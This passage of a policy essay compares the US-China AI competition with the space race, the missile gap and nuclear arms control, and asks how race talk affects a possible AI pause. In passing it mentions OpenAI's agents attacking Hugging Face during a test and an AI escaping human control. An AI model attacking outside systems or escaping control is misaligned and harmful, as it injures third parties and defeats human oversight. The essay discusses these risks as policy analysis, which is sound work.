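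The alarm also led Americans to badly overestimate the Soviet missile force. Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. An intelligence estimate from early that year had projected that the Soviets would have well over 100 long-range missiles by mid-1961. After American spy satellites began photographing the launch sites, a September 1961 estimate cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four. The United States was well ahead, but it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

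Kennedy chose the Moon because he thought Americans could get there first. In April 1961, eight days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson in a memo which space project promised "dramatic results in which we could win". The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun replied that the United States had an "excellent chance" of making the first landing. A landing would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so both countries would have to build a new one. On May 25 Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing before the end of the decade.

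Kennedy was less attached to the race than that speech suggests. In September 1963 he asked the United Nations why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition", and proposed a joint expedition. On November 12 he ordered NASA's head to prepare plans for cooperation with the Soviets, including on lunar landings. An assassin killed him ten days later. Congress then barred NASA from spending that year's money on a joint landing with any other country unless Congress consented. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had not accepted the offer, though his son later said that his father was coming round to it.

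The Soviet government didn't decide to land a cosmonaut on the Moon until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, as the historian Asif Siddiqi recounts in *Challenge to Apollo*. It kept the decision secret. Rival design bureaus fought over the money, and the giant N1 rocket failed in all four test flights. One failure destroyed a launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Soviet officials then claimed that they had never been racing, and admitted the truth only in 1989.

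The worst accidents came in 1967. On January 27 a fire killed three American astronauts during a ground test of Apollo 1, in a cabin full of pure oxygen with a hatch they could not open in time. In April the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1's parachute failed. Every earlier uncrewed Soyuz test had gone badly wrong. The Soviets flew no crew for 18 months after Komarov's death. NASA flew none for 20 months after the fire and still met Kennedy's deadline for a moon landing.

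On the day of the Apollo fire, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit and forbids countries from claiming the Moon, so the first country to land would win prestige but no territory. NASA's share of federal spending had already peaked at about 4.4 percent in 1966, and it fell below 1 percent by 1975. NASA canceled the last three planned landings, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972.

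### How the comparison entered AI policy

In 2017 China's State Council announced that it aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Booz Allen, a defense contractor and consultancy, and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest over AI with the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

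A copy of that article posted by Subrealism (2017) likens the Chinese plan to the space policy that President Eisenhower's government issued ten months after Sputnik. Taken literally, the comparison puts China in the position the United States was in then, behind and organizing to catch up. But the article went on to warn that the United States was the one in danger. In November 2017, *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (Cohen, 2017) quoted Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, warning of another "Sputnik moment". The warnings continued in December 2025, when Booz Allen's chief executive told The Washington Times (2025) that letting China pull ahead could threaten the American economy and national security.

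The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 revived the language of the space race. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" (Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). Six months later, the administration's AI Action Plan referred to the space race. The Hill reported at the time that outside observers generally agreed with the administration that the AI race was real and worth winning.

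In November 2025, another of Trump's orders launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Energy Department is to train AI on federal scientific data. The order calls the mission comparable in "urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but it doesn't tell anyone to build a weapon or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. A year earlier, a congressional commission had called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, in a proposal quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

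The two comparisons point to different policies. The Manhattan Project was a secret government program, and a government that ran frontier AI that way could pause it by ordering its own laboratories to stop. The Action Plan leaves the work to private companies and promises them fewer rules. The Manhattan Project also shows that work begun out of fear of a rival can continue after the rival is found to be far behind. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. As far as historians know, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left for that reason, and the work continued.

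### Companies and the race story

In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. One of the co-authors draws on the paper in Transformer, which gives these examples among others:

| Who | Claim | What they wanted | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make Americans "fall behind" | Lighter rules | Congress was questioning him about a privacy scandal |
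| A federal AI commission, 2021 | China's progress "should concern all Americans" | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls | Many members came from the industry |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, 2024 | The free world's survival was at stake | A trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power | He soon started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers |
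| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, 2025 | "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan for winning | Scale had received a $249 million Pentagon deal |

Companies also used such language when the administration asked for advice on the Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

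All this shows that companies use the story when it helps them. It is weaker evidence that they invented it, because defense officials such as Work had worries of their own, and some of the executives may well believe what they say. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a stronger claim elsewhere, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That claim is as much about China as about lobbying, so the examples in the table can't settle it.

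The race story has also been used to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to defend cutting off China's supply of chips, and the Trump administration has used it to defend removing rules at home. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how its use has spread from deregulation to industrial policy. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Amodei called selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. Believing in the race therefore doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. Amodei has promoted the idea for years, and he now wants the frontier to move more slowly.

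### The best case for the comparison

Rivalry with the Soviet Union drove the United States to build a Moon rocket in less than a decade. At its height, Apollo employed about 400,000 people, most of them at private contractors. Congress is unlikely to have paid for that out of scientific curiosity. If the United States wants much more money and talent for AI, including AI safety, fear of China is probably the most reliable way to get them.

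The Soviet Union was also racing to the Moon, but it kept its program secret. After Apollo 11, many Americans wrongly accepted the Soviet claim that there had been no race. Similarly, the fact that China's leaders don't talk about superintelligence does not show that China isn't racing to build it.

However, the dates weaken this second argument. When Kennedy committed the United States to the Moon in 1961, the Soviet government had no approved plan to land there. It adopted one three years later, after watching Apollo grow. The United States was right that it had a secret competitor in 1969, but it had probably helped create that competitor.

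### Where AI differs from the Moon race

Kennedy set a goal that anyone could check, with a deadline. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson object in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published by Lawfare, that AI has no such finish line and that capabilities just keep accumulating. Bauschard adds that nobody could say who was winning if one country led in frontier models while the other led in robotics or in putting AI to use. Even the space race had a clear winner only because people came to judge it by the Moon landing. The Soviets had won most of the earlier contests, including the first satellite, the first person in orbit and the first spacewalk.

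Recursive self-improvement might provide a finish line, if the first country to achieve it pulled away for good. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because AI's performance has tended to rise with the logarithm of the resources put in. In its simplest form, that means

performance = a + b × log(compute)

leader's margin = b × log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

If the leader always has 16 times as much compute as the follower, its margin stays the same however large both totals become. The margin grows only if the ratio grows, for example because AI invents better methods that the follower can't copy. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this. They may be right, but the pattern they rely on comes from a period when people did most of the research, so it is not strong evidence about what happens when AI does most of it.

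Because the AI race has no end point, nobody can say when a promise to slow down after winning would take effect. Congress could let NASA's budget shrink because astronauts had landed on the Moon. The Action Plan, by contrast, defines success as having the largest AI "ecosystem", and a country that has it must keep racing to stay ahead.

The space race also differed in who bore the risk. The astronauts and the cosmonaut who died in 1967 had volunteered for their own countries' programs. But Hugging Face had no part in the test during which OpenAI's agents attacked it, and an AI that escaped human control could harm China even if an American company had built it. A country that wins the race keeps the whole benefit, while other countries share the harm from any disaster it causes, so it will tend to take more risk than is good for everyone. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by the AI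 safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

Followers also learn more from the leader in AI than they did in the space race. Watching Apollo 11 did not help Soviet engineers make the N1's 30 first-stage engines work together. But Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after OpenAI's o1. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) had already suggested that commercial development might spread military AI quickly and limit the advantage of going first.

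Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and EUV lithography, where success depends on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI chips are hard to copy, as the Moon rocket was, but training methods spread more like a published paper. Stopping American research would therefore slow Chinese companies somewhat, whereas stopping Apollo would not have slowed the Soviet N1 rocket.

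Progress was also easier to see in the space race, at least for governments. The N1 stood about 105 meters tall, and American satellites photographed it and its launch pads. In April 1968 US intelligence expected a Soviet Moon landing in late 1971 or, more likely, in 1972, well after Apollo's. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. The missile gap is therefore a better guide to AI than the Moon race. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength, and a presidential candidate repeated the alarm before satellites had settled the matter. Epoch's high estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than five times its low one, so the US could easily overestimate a rival again.

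Finally, the US government was Apollo's only customer. NASA set the schedule, Congress paid for it, and a president could slow it down or offer to share it. Frontier AI is run by private companies that spend their investors' money and compete mainly with one another. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) writes that the race to AGI that actually exists is "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". The critic may underrate DeepSeek and Alibaba, but OpenAI and Anthropic would keep competing even if China dropped out. A president who wanted them to stop would need a law as well as a deal with Xi.

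### Is China trying to win the same race?

There is a fair amount of evidence that the United States and China are racing on AI. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) analyzes government documents and strategy papers from the United States, China and the European Union. It finds support for the expectation of an intensifying US-China race and suggests that a desire for status may be driving it. Status was also the main reward for reaching the Moon. The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* argues that AI is an existential priority for the Communist Party. The Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan of AI investment, and Chinese authorities have told AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's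 ultimate goal was superintelligence.

Most of this shows that Beijing wants to be strong in AI, which hardly anyone disputes. It is less clear that the government wants to be first to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race, and little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. (Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, which took a similar view in 2025, so the two papers are not independent.) Turbov (2026), a researcher at Cambridge, writes that Washington measures leadership by computing scale, market value and test scores, while Beijing looks at how widely people use AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this description. Its main targets are for use of AI agents and devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

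Rapley's *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026) compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* describes another contest, over whose technology other countries will buy. China may be trying hard to win that contest.

Chinese leaders' public statements shouldn't count for much, given the Soviet example. Their actions are more informative. Beijing has kept most of its companies' approved H200s out of the mainland, although those chips would have helped them train larger models. It has also let those companies publish the weights of many of their best models, whereas the Soviet Union never published the plans for its N1 moon rocket. A government that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the world would probably have done neither. Washington hasn't acted consistently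 with that belief either, since it licensed the export of the H200s.

China's government is probably not racing to superintelligence as American officials describe, though some Chinese companies may be, and the government could change its mind quickly. Even if it isn't racing, Chinese companies could overtake American ones during a US-only pause, because a government that just wanted better models for its factories would still let DeepSeek and Alibaba train them. Rapley thinks Beijing takes many of AI's dangers more seriously than Washington does, but still doesn't expect it to slow down. China's aims would matter more to an agreement, because a government that cares mostly about using AI would give up less by freezing the frontier than one whose main goal was to reach superintelligence first.

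### Why nuclear arms control is an imperfect guide

People who want an agreement often compare AI with nuclear weapons instead. This comparison helps their case because the United States and the Soviet Union limited a dangerous technology while distrusting each other. They also helped each other with safety outside any treaty. The United States shared information with the Soviets about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing solutions to AI alignment in the same way, because no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The idea is sensible, but a permissive action link doesn't make a warhead more powerful, while a method for making a model obey its developer can also make the model a better product or weapon.

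Numerical limits have a less encouraging history in arms control. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers on each side but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries then fitted more warheads to their missiles, and the American strategic arsenal roughly doubled during the 1970s. A training threshold has the same weakness, because better methods would let developers train more capable models while staying under it. Those methods would also spread to countries and companies that hadn't signed.

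Deterrence is a poor model for AI as well. A nuclear missile does nothing until someone launches it, and each side holds back because the other could retaliate. An AI system could do serious damage during a test that its owner thought was safe, and the threat of retaliation would not prevent that. Relations between two countries with equally capable models would not necessarily be stable either. Rendall and his co-authors worry that governments might believe AI could find an enemy's submarines or block its missiles, and so become more willing to strike first in a crisis. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts, even if a superintelligence made them. If Fearon is right, a country with nuclear weapons could survive coming second in AI, and the argument that Washington must win whatever the consequences is much weaker.

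The nuclear precedent closest to today's situation is the Baruch Plan, which failed. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international agency. It would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspectors and give up its program while it was still behind. It refused, and tested a bomb in 1949. The major treaties on long-range missiles came only after the Soviets had roughly caught up. If China reasons the same way, it will be easier to persuade when its models are nearly as good as American ones, but the United States is trying to keep it from catching up.

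### What the race story does to a pause

Several critics argue that talk of a race can bring one about. Arbel and Tokson describe how each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which then invests more. A group of British experts worry less about whether the framing is accurate than about its power to fulfill itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" already under way, in which American controls provoke a Chinese response that leads to harsher controls. But those controls are policies rather than talk, and China would object to losing its chips however Washington described the competition.

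The space race gives these critics some support. The Soviets joined the race to the Moon three years after Kennedy announced it, and Congress moved to block his proposed joint mission before Moscow had agreed to anything. Once politicians have told voters that a contest will decide the fate of the free world, cooperating with the rival looks like surrender. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A pause is one of the few AI policies that invoking China would not help to pass.

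Yet the two superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty at the height of the space race, and Trump has agreed to an AI dialogue with Xi while insisting that America must win. Talk of a race has not stopped these governments from negotiating over things they didn't think would decide the contest. Unfortunately for advocates of a pause, American officials think training stronger models will decide the AI race.

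The idea of a new space race is probably a bigger obstacle to a pause by the United States alone than to one agreed with China, because opponents could describe a unilateral pause as dropping out and a joint one as a draw. It is not the main obstacle in either case. Even if everyone in Washington stopped saying "race", American companies would still be about seven months ahead, and China would still have its chips and its reasons not to stop. But the language makes it harder to discuss how much those facts matter, since a politician who thinks the country is in a race will treat any loss of speed as a defeat.

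NASA's pause in crewed flights in 1967 suggests a way around this. NASA said that the spacecraft was unsafe, rebuilt it and kept testing its rockets without crews. It did not present the 20 months without astronauts in space as leaving the race. A president could describe a short AI pause in the same terms, especially after an accident, but a ten-year pause would be much harder to describe as repairs.
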